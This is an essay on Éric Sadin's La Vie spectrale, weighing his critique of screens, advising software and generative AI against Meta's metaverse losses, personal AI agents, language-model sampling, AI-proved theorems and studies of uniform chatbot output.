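# Éric Sadin's La Vie spectrale (2023) on the metaverse and generative AI

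## The book, its author and what "spectral" means

*La Vie spectrale* (2023), subtitled *Penser l'ère du métavers et des IA génératives* (roughly, "thinking the age of the metaverse and generative AI"), is a philosophical essay by the French writer and philosopher Éric Sadin. It is about people who spend much of their day dealing with software that advises them, chatbots and other people on screens, none of which are physically present. Sadin calls this existence "spectral life". He argues that these bodiless presences are replacing direct contact with people and things, and that machines have now also started to take over the making of language and images.

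The Paris publisher Grasset released the 272-page book on 18 October 2023. Margarita Martínez translated it into Spanish as *La vida espectral* (2024) for the Buenos Aires publisher Caja Negra, and page numbers below refer to that edition. There seems to be no Italian version, although one of Sadin's earlier books has been available in Italian since 2018. His following abroad is mostly Spanish-speaking. In *Technocritique and its limits* (2025), the media scholar Thomas Sutherland writes that Spanish-language academics cite Sadin heavily but English-language ones have seldom discussed him.

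### The earlier books

Sadin told Cortes (2020), in an interview for *El País*, that he began exploring the internet in 1998 with the same excitement as most people and only later came to worry about surveillance. By the time of *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016), he was describing the spread of Silicon Valley's business model as a colonisation that countries carry out on themselves, because governments, universities and business schools import the model in the belief that they have no choice. In *World Siliconization*, an English extract from that book, Sadin argues that societies consequently stop deliberating together about a development they take to be inevitable, and that individuals lose the autonomy of their own judgement. *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018) explains how this happens. Sadin there calls AI an "alētheic" power, from the Greek *alētheia*, truth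 understood as unveiling. A system assesses a situation and presents its finding as the truth, and somebody is then expected to act on it. Cortes gives the example of a job applicant who taps at red dots and hums a tune for a recruitment platform, meets no human being, and learns from a notification on her phone that she will not go through to the next round. If hospitals, firms and ministries work the same way, people have less and less left to argue about. Sadin therefore concludes, in the restatement Arroyo (2025) gives in *Éric Sadin y la inteligencia artificial como desafío mayor de la contemporaneidad*, that this is the end of politics, in the sense of a society's will to act for its common interest.

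Much of Sadin's framework comes from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, whose *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954) was the source of half the 2018 book's title. Ellul used *la technique* to mean a self-reinforcing logic of efficiency that spreads into every activity, whatever anyone intends. Sutherland finds Sadin's picture of the digital world strikingly close to this idea.

Sadin published two more books between 2018 and *La Vie spectrale*, and *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d'Éric Sadin* (Ouellet, 2023) reviews both. In *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* (2020), he describes a person who, disappointed by liberal democracy and able to say so on his phone, comes to recognise no norm but his own. In the practical sequel, *Faire sécession* (2021), he calls for self-governing collectives supported by public money. The tyrant of the 2020 book returns in a weaker state in *La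 Vie spectrale*. He still believes himself all-powerful, but he now lives "as if sheltered" (p. 185) among systems that seem to arrange everything to suit him.

### From lockdown to ChatGPT

Sadin told Sarchman (2024), in an interview for the Argentine magazine *Ñ*, that he had originally wanted to study the "pixelation" of life during the Covid lockdowns. By this he meant the move of work, study, shopping and social life to screens. People had discovered that they could hold government summits and birthday parties remotely. Then, in October 2021, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rename itself Meta and build the metaverse.

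The metaverse usually means a shared, immersive digital environment. A person puts on a headset and enters as an avatar (a figure representing the user), and can then meet other people's avatars, attend a meeting or buy things. Sadin uses the word much more broadly. He described it to Sarchman as the industrial project of fitting life to the screen and doing away with distance. An online medical appointment is already part of the metaverse by that definition, so Grasset could advertise the book by saying that the metaverse is already a reality around us. The broad definition means that poor headset sales wouldn't refute Sadin's claim, but it also makes it hard to say what would count against it.

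On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed requests in fluent prose, and Sadin had to rework the manuscript. Developers train generative AI systems such as ChatGPT on very large collections of texts, pictures or recordings until they can produce new items of the same kind. The user types an instruction, called a prompt, and receives a paragraph, an image or a voice. The software in Sadin's earlier books mostly measured, predicted and recommended rather than composing new material. By May 2023 he was speaking at the Buenos Aires Book Fair under the title "Philosophy of the metaverse and ChatGPT", and Página/12 (2023) reported that he called ChatGPT's arrival an earthquake.

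The table of contents still shows that Sadin combined two subjects. Only one of the twelve chapters has generative AI in its title, and it takes up about eighteen pages at the end of the second part. ChatGPT comes back in the fourth part, where Sadin discusses language, but most of the structure would suit a book about screens and recommendation. He seems to have felt this himself, since he told Sarchman in April 2024 that he meant to write another, small book on generative AI alone. That book is presumably *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, which L'échappée published in October 2025, though it is longer than he planned. Its Spanish translation, *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (2026), has forty more pages than *La vida espectral*.

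### The plan of the argument, and the kind of book it is

The book has a long introduction, four parts of three chapters each, and an epilogue. In the first part, "The fractal trinity" (a fractal is a pattern that repeats at every scale), Sadin claims that the same structures recur in machines, bodies and society (p. 55), and that the screen is the device that now holds bodies in place. The second, "The refabrication of the real", concerns software that monitors life as it happens and reshapes reality to fit each person's estimated wants. In the third, "The ghost other", he follows human relations from the letter to the video call and finds that other people's physical presence gradually diminishes. In the fourth, he traces what he calls desubjectivation, the loss of the capacity to judge, speak and act in one's own name. Hartwig Acosta (2024), who reviewed the book for an Argentine university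 journal, describes the epilogue, "Horizon(s)", as a call to act and to recover what people have given up.

David Zerbib, in a *Le Monde des Livres* review, fairly placed Sadin in critical theory, the kind of philosophy that describes a society in order to expose the domination in it (quoted in L'échappée's sheet for *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, 2025). Sadin ran no experiment or survey for *La Vie spectrale*. He argues from history, other philosophers and cases, and some of the history is ingenious. Ramos Castro (2024), in an admiring academic review, singles out the idea that the shop window was commercial capitalism's first interface, an ancestor of the screen. Sadin also likes to open with a story. *La silicolonizzazione del mondo* (2018), the Italian edition of his 2016 book, opens with the plot of *Margin Call*, a film about a bank that unloads its worthless securities on unsuspecting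 clients in a single night.

Readers disagree about the value of this method. Libération (2025) reports that some see Sadin as a prophet of doom and others as an exceptionally clear-sighted whistle-blower. Sutherland partly sympathises with both views. He credits Sadin with predicting in 2018 that chatbots and virtual assistants would become almost the only interface between people and the world, and he thinks events have largely justified Sadin's pessimism. But he complains that Sadin despises the technology industry's rhetoric yet is remarkably willing to believe its boasts, and that Sadin adds so many historical turning points from book to book that it is hard to tell which was decisive.

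Sutherland drew those complaints from the four books of 2013 to 2018, but they fit this one too. In the introduction, Sadin calls 9 January 2007, the day Apple presented the iPhone, one of the key days in human history, and a few pages later he says the pandemic plunged humanity into a new atmosphere. His talks and interviews add Zuckerberg's announcement and the release of ChatGPT, making four ruptures in under sixteen years. If people have lost some power of judgement over that time, Sadin's chronology does little to show which change was responsible. Zuckerberg's announcement is also good evidence of what Meta hoped to sell, but much weaker evidence of how people were going to live.

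### Hamlet and his ghosts

*La Vie spectrale* opens with the first act of *Hamlet*. At midnight, on the walls of Elsinore, a ghost draws the prince away from his companions. It tells him that his uncle Claudius murdered his father by pouring poison into the sleeping king's ear, that the story of a snakebite is false, and that Hamlet must avenge him. Sadin dwells on why Hamlet believes this. The ghost's supernatural nature gives its words an aura, but the message also confirms something Hamlet had already considered and pushed aside. The rest of the play follows from his decision to listen.

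Sadin then turns to the present, where the ghosts are the applications on a phone, an "army" of them constantly pointing out the best thing to do next. Hamlet changed the course of his life after hearing one grave message, whereas the owner of a phone hears from ghosts all day and, in Sadin's words, reacts "night and day, to an avalanche of signals". The comparison depends on the difference between acting, which here means forming a purpose and holding to it without being prompted, and reacting, which means dealing with the latest signal and then being ready for another. For Sadin, the result is crowds of Hamlets on a planetary scale, in a machine version.

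Arroyo connects the ghost with the alētheic power described in the 2018 book, which explains why Sadin chose this play. Like AI in Sadin's earlier account, the dead king reveals a truth that his listener could not have reached alone and tells him what to do about it.

The comparison leaves out much of Shakespeare's plot, though. Hamlet suspects that the ghost may be a devil, has actors perform the murder so that he can watch his uncle Claudius's face, and puts off his revenge for most of the play. Sadin mentions the performance only as a way of exposing Claudius. If he had treated it as a test of whether the ghost was telling the truth, he would have had a sharper contrast between a prince who checks his source and a driver who follows the suggested route. He would also have had to show that people today fail to check, which no reading of *Hamlet* can establish.

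Sadin's treatment of the ghosts' motives is also awkward. He grants that the old king's ghost meant his son no harm, but describes the new ghosts as full of malice. Software has no malice, so the charge makes sense only against the companies that decide what an application recommends and earn money when people comply. The ghost metaphor is not much help in understanding these companies, because they have offices, owners and accounts.

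### What the word "spectre" has to carry

Sadin uses "ghost" and "spectre" for several things, most often software that gives advice. He writes that ever more omniscient ghosts will soon have the right word for each of us, day and night (p. 119). He also turns the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage", an image for a life ruled by rational calculation, into a cage of pixels full of ghosts (p. 122). At the Buenos Aires fair, he called the voice of Siri, Apple's assistant, spectral.

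Sadin also applies this vocabulary to human beings. When lockdown sent people to their screens, he writes, humanity found itself in "a purely spectral atmosphere" (p. 27), and people saw one another only in a fleeting, partial and "spectral" way (p. 161). In a passage that Ramos Castro quotes, society itself becomes listless and ghostly.

Sarchman introduced her interview with a further meaning, the spectre as a looming threat, which she took from the dictionary of the Real Academia Española. This meaning suits the book's mood, but Sadin's argument doesn't depend on it.

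The software and the people on screens are both present without a body, which works rather well as a description of experience. A message from a chatbot and a message from a sister abroad appear on the same screen, in the same typeface, perhaps with the same buzz. Systems that speak in a pleasant human voice make the two even more alike. Grasset presents the book as a "contemporary phenomenology", a study of how things appear to those who live among them, and on that level the word "spectral" can describe both.

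The word "spectre" is less useful when Sadin discusses harm. A sister on a video call can visit in person and can be hurt by a careless reply, but there is nobody behind a chatbot. Sadin fears that software that gives advice will weaken judgement, and that life among images of people will weaken attachment and the sense that others are real. Either could happen without the other, so each claim needs its own evidence. Ramos Castro makes a similar complaint about Sadin's many capitalisms (of "devouring", of "the fixing of bodies", of "hyperpersonalisation"), which leave a reader unsure whether these are separate phenomena or one phenomenon under several names. "Spectre" has the opposite problem, because a single name covers things that may need different remedies. For example, friends who meet for dinner instead of making video calls have solved the problem of the absent body, but they may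 still have picked the restaurant because an application put it at the top of the list.

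## How screens and advising software detach people from the world

### From the iPhone to lockdown

Sadin traces the habit of letting an application choose a restaurant to 9 January 2007, when Steve Jobs presented the iPhone in San Francisco. He credits the device with three new functions: an internet connection that is, in theory, constant; a touchscreen that creates an almost "carnal" bond between phone and owner; and geolocation, which places every body on the map. He thinks the applications mattered more than any of these. They began as web pages reduced to fit a small screen but soon gave advice as well, and Sadin believes the long-term ambition was to cover all of daily life.

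Sadin's date is slightly too early for this argument. The first iPhone had no GPS chip, and Apple didn't open its App Store until July 2008. Correcting the date weakens his argument little, but it suggests that the break he describes came from the App Store, which let thousands of firms reach phone owners, rather than from the iPhone itself.

Sadin calls the result "algorithmic Shinto". Shinto means "the way of the gods" in Japanese, and he has in mind spirits that watch over people and offer them protection and help. He thinks phone owners treat advising software in much the same way, as a guide that knows more than they do. His most recent example is an assistant that Google was testing in August 2023 to give life advice. The comparison captures the trust involved, but it leaves out that phones send alerts nobody requested, whereas worshippers choose to visit a shrine.

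An economy has grown up around this advice. Sadin calls it a regime of "universal automated matching", in which companies estimate what each person needs or wants and supply the offer that best fits the estimate. He finds the same principle in shopping, work, education and entertainment. In his view, it abolishes the gap that used to separate people from one another and from things. That gap presumably includes the time in which someone might look around, change her mind or come across something she wasn't looking for. An estimate can also help to make itself true. Someone who plays one sad song may get a week of sad songs, and if she listens to them, the company treats that as confirmation of its estimate.

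Nobody can heed the software all the time. Sadin writes that companies had assigned specialised teams to eliminate these "segments of emptiness", but that the Covid lockdowns, a pure accident of history, eliminated them instead. In a phrase that Ramos Castro and Hartwig Acosta both quote, the flows of life became confused with digital flows. The metaverse would then close whatever gaps reopened when people left the house, since someone wearing a headset cannot easily look away. However, lockdown is weaker evidence than this argument needs, because a person who uses Zoom when the law has shut her office hasn't shown that she prefers it.

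### Bodies that keep still

In the first part of the book, Sadin traces this recent story much further back. In Ramos Castro's summary, the steam engine is the model for the structures that recur in Sadin's "fractal trinity" of technology, body and society. Coal and water oppose each other inside the machine, the worker's strength resists being reduced to mechanical motion, and workers struggle with owners outside the factory. Then came management and, in the 1950s, cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Cyberneticians hoped to build computer systems that could administer complex human affairs (p. 61). Sadin thinks the purpose was less to control people than to analyse movements, so that people and goods would keep moving in ways that served an organisation's goals or profits (pp. 64–65).

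Hartwig Acosta explains that, for Sadin, television and the personal computer cut viewers off from their surroundings by bringing distant things close and making nearby things distant. Once people shopped, talked, managed their households and took in culture through the computer, the world's main point of convergence lay inside the screen (p. 75). Capitalism had long promoted restless movement, but it could now also profit from people who stayed where they were. Sadin calls this new form a "capitalism of the fixing of bodies" (p. 83). Because screens engage mainly sight, the industry next had to promise immersive experiences that would involve more of the body while people remained seated.

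The trinity is a weak explanation. Coal heating water is not a struggle in the trade unionist's sense, and even a real likeness between machines, bodies and societies wouldn't show which of them was changing the others. Sadin's later claim that bodies are being fixed in place also fits the iPhone poorly. Geolocation is useful because the phone's owner moves about, and smartphones let people use maps and email away from a desk. When a customer has dinner delivered at home, a courier still has to travel. Sadin's earlier formula, in which movement continues but serves somebody else's goals, describes both the courier and the phone owner better.

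### A cage made to measure

The "refabrication of the real" begins with monitoring. The software produces an automated expert assessment and can use it to make immediate recommendations to people and organisations (p. 100). Sadin contrasts this with the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's remark that the real is what one bumps into. One finds a shop shut, for example, or a friend in a bad mood. The software is meant to remove such bumps before anyone reaches them, and Sadin claims that it then remakes reality rather than merely imitating it. Navigation is probably the clearest case. An application that sends thousands of drivers down a side street changes that street even for residents who never installed it.

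Hyperpersonalisation gives each person a different version of this adjusted world. Sadin's "cage of pixels" reworks an image from Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, a casing as hard as steel, which stood for an economic order that shapes the life of everyone born into it, whether or not they share the religious beliefs that helped to build it. Ramos Castro says that the material has changed while the function, extreme rationalisation, stays the same, but this understates the difference, because Sadin's cage is fitted to each person, while Weber's casing has one shape that everyone must fit. A fitted cage is harder to notice but also easier to leave, at least at first, because a person can ignore a recommendation. Sadin writes that personalisation silences our power of action, which depends on our using our own judgement (p. 120). To establish that, he would have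 to show that people gradually stop rejecting the software's suggestions.

### Other people at a distance

Sadin argues that each step from the letter to Zoom has taken people further from others' "raw presence" and their warmth, both physical and emotional (p. 150). He sees a growing "relational reductionism" (p. 160) and, after lockdown, a "collective isolation" (p. 161), in which everybody is connected but alone.

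The sequence doesn't really show a steady decline. A letter carries neither face nor voice, a telephone call carries the voice, and a video call carries both. If presence has diminished, it must be because calls have replaced visits and days at the office. Showing that they have would take evidence of how people spend their time, which the history of the devices doesn't provide. Sadin is more persuasive about work, where an employer can decide to hold a meeting online, and colleagues who would once have gone to lunch together afterwards see each other only during the meeting.

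People who use an avatar also choose what others will see. Hartwig Acosta quotes Sadin's prediction of a "gigantic market" in avatar appearance (p. 171). He worries that people who rely on such systems will stop sharing a common order and follow their own chaotic impulses, in an environment he calls "essentially psychiatric" (p. 167). Worse, in his view, they will find this impoverished state attractive.

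### The quarrels with Baudrillard and Zuboff

Sadin rejects the theory of the French sociologist Jean Baudrillard, who argued in *Simulacres et simulation* (1981) that images had stopped depending on originals. Baudrillard defined a simulacrum as a copy of something that does not exist, and hyperreality as the condition in which people take a world generated from such models for reality. Ramos Castro reports that Sadin honours him as a forerunner but considers the concept obsolete, because simulation does not describe the refabrication of the real. For Sadin, the simulacrum no longer passes for the real, and "pure appearance" is becoming the place where our realities are most alive (p. 171).

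Ramos Castro objects that Sadin never explains why refabrication couldn't be a relative of the simulacrum, or at least of hyperreality. His example is fake news, which caters to people's wants in the way Sadin denounces but still simulates something. This is perhaps not the best example, since a false report pretends to describe an event, as any lie does. Sadin's own sentence about pure appearance supports the objection better, because an appearance that people inhabit as their reality is nearly a definition of the hyperreal. Sadin does identify one real difference. A navigation system addresses each driver separately, measures the response and adjusts the next instruction, and nothing did that for millions of people in 1981. But this difference justifies updating Baudrillard's theory rather than discarding it, as Sadin does.

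His case against Shoshana Zuboff is weaker. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she describes companies that record more of people's behaviour than they need to run a service, turn the surplus into predictions, and sell those predictions to business customers, above all advertisers. Sadin denies that this is happening and sees only "a robotic monitoring of the flows of life", increasingly in real time (p. 104). Ramos Castro asks whether surveillance has ended just because the spectral voices seem busier monitoring data, predicting desires and manipulating acts. It hasn't, because nobody can monitor a life without collecting a record of it. Zuboff also argues that companies discovered that the surest way to predict behaviour is to steer it, which covers a good part of what Sadin says she missed. One of her examples is *Pokémon Go*, a phone game that led players to businesses that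 had paid for visitors.

"Monitoring" helps explain why people consent, since many who would object to being spied on want to be warned about traffic or an irregular heartbeat.

### What became of Meta's metaverse

The metaverse was supposed to complete the process. Three years after the book appeared, Meta's version can be assessed, using the usual, narrow sense of the word. In *Le métavers est mort*, Perez (2024) cites a French government mission of October 2022 that also expected the shared space to continue after a user logs off. Perez adds that Meta promised 10,000 European jobs in October 2021 to build the metaverse, and that Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts a year later.

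Reality Labs, the division for headsets, glasses and virtual worlds, had by then been losing billions for years. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts its losses from late 2020 to mid-2026 at about $88 billion. It also reports that Meta cut hundreds of jobs there after a $6 billion quarterly loss announced in January 2026. The third quarter added $4.13 billion, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026), bringing the total to roughly $92 billion. Some of that went to smart glasses rather than the metaverse. The division's third-quarter revenue was $443 million, 6% less than a year earlier, because Meta sold fewer Quest headsets. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would slow its spending on virtual reality and put "personal superintelligence" first. Meta still expects the division to lose about $15 billion in 2027.

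Meta meant Horizon Worlds to be an immersive alternative to the phone, where users would meet as avatars, but it is becoming something people play on their phones. Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* that Meta decided in March to drop it from headsets and keep it only on phones, then partly reversed the decision within days. In September the company announced that most of the worlds would move to Horizon Create, an app for making and playing mobile games.

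Smart glasses have done better, and Output Lag notes that growing revenue from them offset part of the fall in headset sales. The latest pair fits Sadin's argument about advising software, since it has Meta's AI assistant built in and the wearer can consult it all day. But it weakens his argument about enclosure, because the wearer is out in the street, moving around, with other people in full view. Meta still plans to sell a more enclosed device, $1,299.99 virtual-reality glasses meant as a private cinema and workspace, from spring 2027.

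### Agents instead of avatars

Meta's new priority looks much more like the software in Sadin's opening pages. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents a personal agent, a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, and says that it "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Sadin had imagined the ghosts on a phone devotedly asking what they could do for us. According to Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026), the user asks for an email or a good price on a purchase, and Muse works out a plan and carries it out once the user has authorised it. A second agent, Sentinel, helps ensure that Muse does nothing the user hasn't approved.

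More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's rival, Dots, can browse, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Dots cost $100 a month until 2 December 2026, when OpenAI opened it to $20 subscribers and brought it to Europe, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

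Sadin expected something like this. In April 2024 he told Sarchman that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the great industrial project as giving everyone a super-assistant that would recommend, advise and make decisions. Sutherland faults Sadin for believing the industry's boasts, but companies are now delivering on this one. However, ten million accounts amount to fewer than three for every hundred people in the two countries, and setting up an account involves much less than handing over one's decisions.

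The agents also work differently from the applications of 2023. Forlini mentions that OpenAI tests them on jobs such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists. Someone who delegates these jobs may well receive fewer signals and have an hour away from the screen. Gaps in users' attention, which Sadin thought companies had to eliminate, matter less when the software can keep working through them. So the agents are evidence for what he says about delegated decisions, but against his picture of people reacting day and night to an "avalanche" of notifications.

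They also bear on Sadin's disagreement with Zuboff. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Meta promises to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising, and OpenAI charges for Dots by subscription. If users pay and the promise holds, Zuboff's model of predictions sold to advertisers fits these products less well, and Sadin's "monitoring" fits them better. Yet in October 2025, discussing his later book, Sadin told Libération that chatbots would find the words most likely to touch each person, mainly to make us buy things. Zuboff could have made the same claim. If an agent does the shopping, persuasive words might not even be necessary, since whoever decides which seller it prefers has already influenced the purchase.

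Sadin can respond to the failure of Horizon Worlds because he defines the metaverse broadly. When he described it to Sarchman, he included systems that suggest actions, take over decisions and even anticipate desires. By that definition, Muse is part of the metaverse, and headset sales matter little. Perez, who is far more hopeful about the technology, defends the metaverse in a similar way, by including almost anything that makes digital activity more immersive.

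Sadin's wide definition made him hard to prove wrong, whether people bought headsets or signed up for agents. It also obscures the difference between how immersion and advice have fared. The chapters on motionless bodies led readers to expect immersion, which most people have so far declined, while advising software has spread quickly without it. To make the claim about detachment testable again, Sadin would have to name something that should change as agents spread, such as the hours people spend together or the share of suggestions they turn down. If millions more people start using agents in 2027 and still see their friends as often as before, he will have been wrong about the software's effect on them, though he was right about the software itself.

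## Machine language and the loss of one's own voice

An AI agent that sends someone's emails usually writes them too. Sadin considers this more serious than letting software pick a restaurant, because he thinks people form their thoughts by finding words for them. In a passage of the 2023 book that Hartwig Acosta quotes, Sadin calls living language, which people speak in their own name and share with others, the other great moral and political challenge of our time, alongside ecology (p. 192).

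Sadin set out his reasoning about language more fully in two interviews after the book appeared, with Sarchman in April 2024 and with Libération in October 2025. In order, it goes like this:

1. A chatbot selects each word by probability, which it calculates from how people have used words in the past.
2. People speak by association. Each person links thoughts differently, and nobody knows exactly what he or she is about to say.
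3. Machine text therefore tends to repeat what people have already said.
4. People who rely on it will write and speak more and more alike.
5. They will also lose the ability to speak in the first person, that is, to find words for what they themselves think.
6. Without that ability people are less free, and society is less plural.

Sadin had made most of this argument by 2024, when he called chatbot output "pseudo-language". The remark that nobody knows their own next words dates from 2025. So does "thanatologos", from the Greek for death and speech, a harsher name for pseudo-language and the title of the first part of Sadin's *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*.

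The term "linguistic capitalism" also belongs to the interviews and the 2025 book, but Sadin didn't coin it. Frédéric Kaplan, a digital humanities scholar in Lausanne, used it in *Le Monde diplomatique* in 2011 to describe Google's trade in words. Advertisers bid on the words people search for, so correcting a misspelling can turn a worthless string of letters into a word Google can sell. Kaplan already suspected that languages would adapt to the software through which people write. Sadin extends the term from Kaplan's market in single words to whole sentences and companionship. He told *Libération* that it means both selling subscriptions to machines that speak in our place and building a continuous, intimate bond between each person and an artificial oracle.

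### How a model picks a word

Sadin gives the example of a message that begins "I'll see you this…", for which WhatsApp proposes "evening" or "afternoon". In 2025 he stated the general rule that, after a given word, the AI selects whichever word has most often followed it. This is a fair description of a crude phone keyboard, but a chatbot works differently.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word) given all the words before it. Longo, in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, writes this as P(Wₙ / W₁, …, Wₙ₋₁). For example, if the conversation has been about lunch, "afternoon" may become likelier than "evening" after the word "this". The model cannot look up which word usually came next, because almost any conversation of a few dozen words is new. During training, developers adjust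 billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well across an enormous body of text. It then applies the patterns it has learned to sentences that were not in that text.

Most chatbots draw the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose a model gives "evening" 0.60, "afternoon" 0.30 and "week" 0.10. If it always took the likeliest word, everybody would get "evening". With random draws, about four people in ten get something else. A setting called temperature changes the odds. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one. At temperature 0.5, this means squaring the three numbers, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by 0.46.

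| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| evening | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| afternoon | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| week | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Developers can also shorten the list before the program draws a word. In top-k sampling, the program keeps only the k most likely words, so with k set to 2, "week" disappears and the other two words have probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33. In top-p sampling, it adds words from most to least likely until their combined probability passes a chosen threshold. Longo thinks companies introduced this randomness to give an illusion of creativity. He has a point, since choosing at random among likely words is a poor model of invention.

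The probabilities also depend on more than past usage. After the initial training, developers usually train the model further on sample answers written by people, on human ratings of its replies, and on mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. A word may become more likely because raters liked answers that contained it, or because it led to a correct solution, even if people had rarely used it in that position.

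Sadin's account of human speech also needs some repair, because people can be quite predictable even when they don't know what they are about to say. And if not knowing the next word were the mark of freedom, a chatbot that picks its words at random would arguably be free too. The 2024 interview has a better version, in which language is the meeting of grammar and common symbols with a person's childhood, memories and reading. On that view the words can be ordinary. Someone who writes "I'll see you this evening" has used the likeliest phrase available, but has also made a promise that another person will rely on.

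### New theorems

A model that could only repeat earlier text could not prove a new theorem. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, announces a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The model proved it in every dimension, using a new auxiliary equation constructed for the purpose, and the result also settles two other famous conjectures. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and a day later had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

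When a model disproved a well-known conjecture in discrete geometry, OpenAI reported that it was a general-purpose system that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics. This counts against a reply Sadin could make, that a machine for mathematics has little to do with one that writes letters.

His wording in 2025 was more cautious than "only repeats". He spoke of a tendency, and of reproduction rather than "full" novelty, which leaves room for new combinations of old ideas. Some of the mathematics fits that description. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's release of 6 October, which covered 372 open problems. One of the most important papers in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a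 strip of any fixed width. Yet the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American, for *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that an AI proof had failed to credit very similar ideas that she and others found in the literature.

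Other results fit Sadin's account less well. Mathematicians had long failed to settle whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Their approach required a way of defining the whole numbers within the fractions that they could not find. The model's proof does not need that definition. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers and expects mathematicians who understand them to do new things with them. People also produce much of their mathematics by combining existing methods. If that counts as repetition, Sadin's contrast between machines and people no longer holds.

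Longo's version of the objection is more careful, because he grants that the output is unpredictable and sometimes unprecedented. He calls this emergence and compares it to the shape of a hurricane, which has the same qualities but which nobody calls creative. He thinks novelty comes from people who take risks within a history, such as a jazz singer who alters a few notes of a standard in front of an audience, or the astronomers who decided to look at the planets from the position of the Sun, which no quantity of data could have forced them to do.

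Yet Longo also makes two claims about mathematics that the 2026 results contradict. He holds that every new proof requires new concepts and structures. Models now produce new proofs, so either they can invent concepts or new proofs don't always need them. He also says that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, because these require chains of connections too long for current methods. But in Lean, "this number is not a zero" means that assuming it is one leads to a contradiction. A checked proof that a region contains no zeros is therefore a proof by contradiction in the everyday sense of the term.

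The point about risk survives, and with it the idea that nobody is speaking. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes reading one of the AI papers, which elaborates at length on routine preliminaries and then introduces the step he considers the crux "without any fuss or fanfare", deep in the fourth section. He could be sure from the Lean version that the proof was correct, but he gained no understanding of it. A person who had struggled with that step would probably have warned the reader about it. OpenAI itself describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

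So Sadin can still call machine text a pseudo-language if he means that it has no speaker, but he can't infer this from its supposed lack of novelty. Another French philosopher, Thibaut Giraud, draws the opposite conclusion from the same technology in *La Parole aux machines* (2025; reviewed in La Vie des idées, 2026), which opens with the thesis that humans have lost their monopoly on language. More theorems won't settle their disagreement, which is about whether language requires a speaker who means what is said.

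### Does everyone end up writing alike?

Correcting Sadin about the most frequent word does little to weaken his fear of uniformity. Random draws may give one person "evening" and another "afternoon", but the two messages are still much the same. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this sameness by collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots. They report detailed results for 25 models. A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that they could score how similar any two answers were. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

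Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the same Chinese family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Even when the temperature was raised to 2, with a filter to keep the text coherent, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, since developers tend to assume a single standard of quality even where readers' tastes differ.

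These numbers make the problem look worse than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline, because two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

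They repeated the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models and collected 750 answers. Jiang and colleagues had found two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In the new sample, the river appeared in 80.5% of answers. The weaver came fourth with 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and there were many rarer metaphors, including glaciers and candles. Much of this variety came from answers that offered several metaphors at once. Among answers with only one, the river's share rose to 85%. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The river's share is high, but neither study collected metaphors from a matched group of people, and people have compared time to a river for a very long time.

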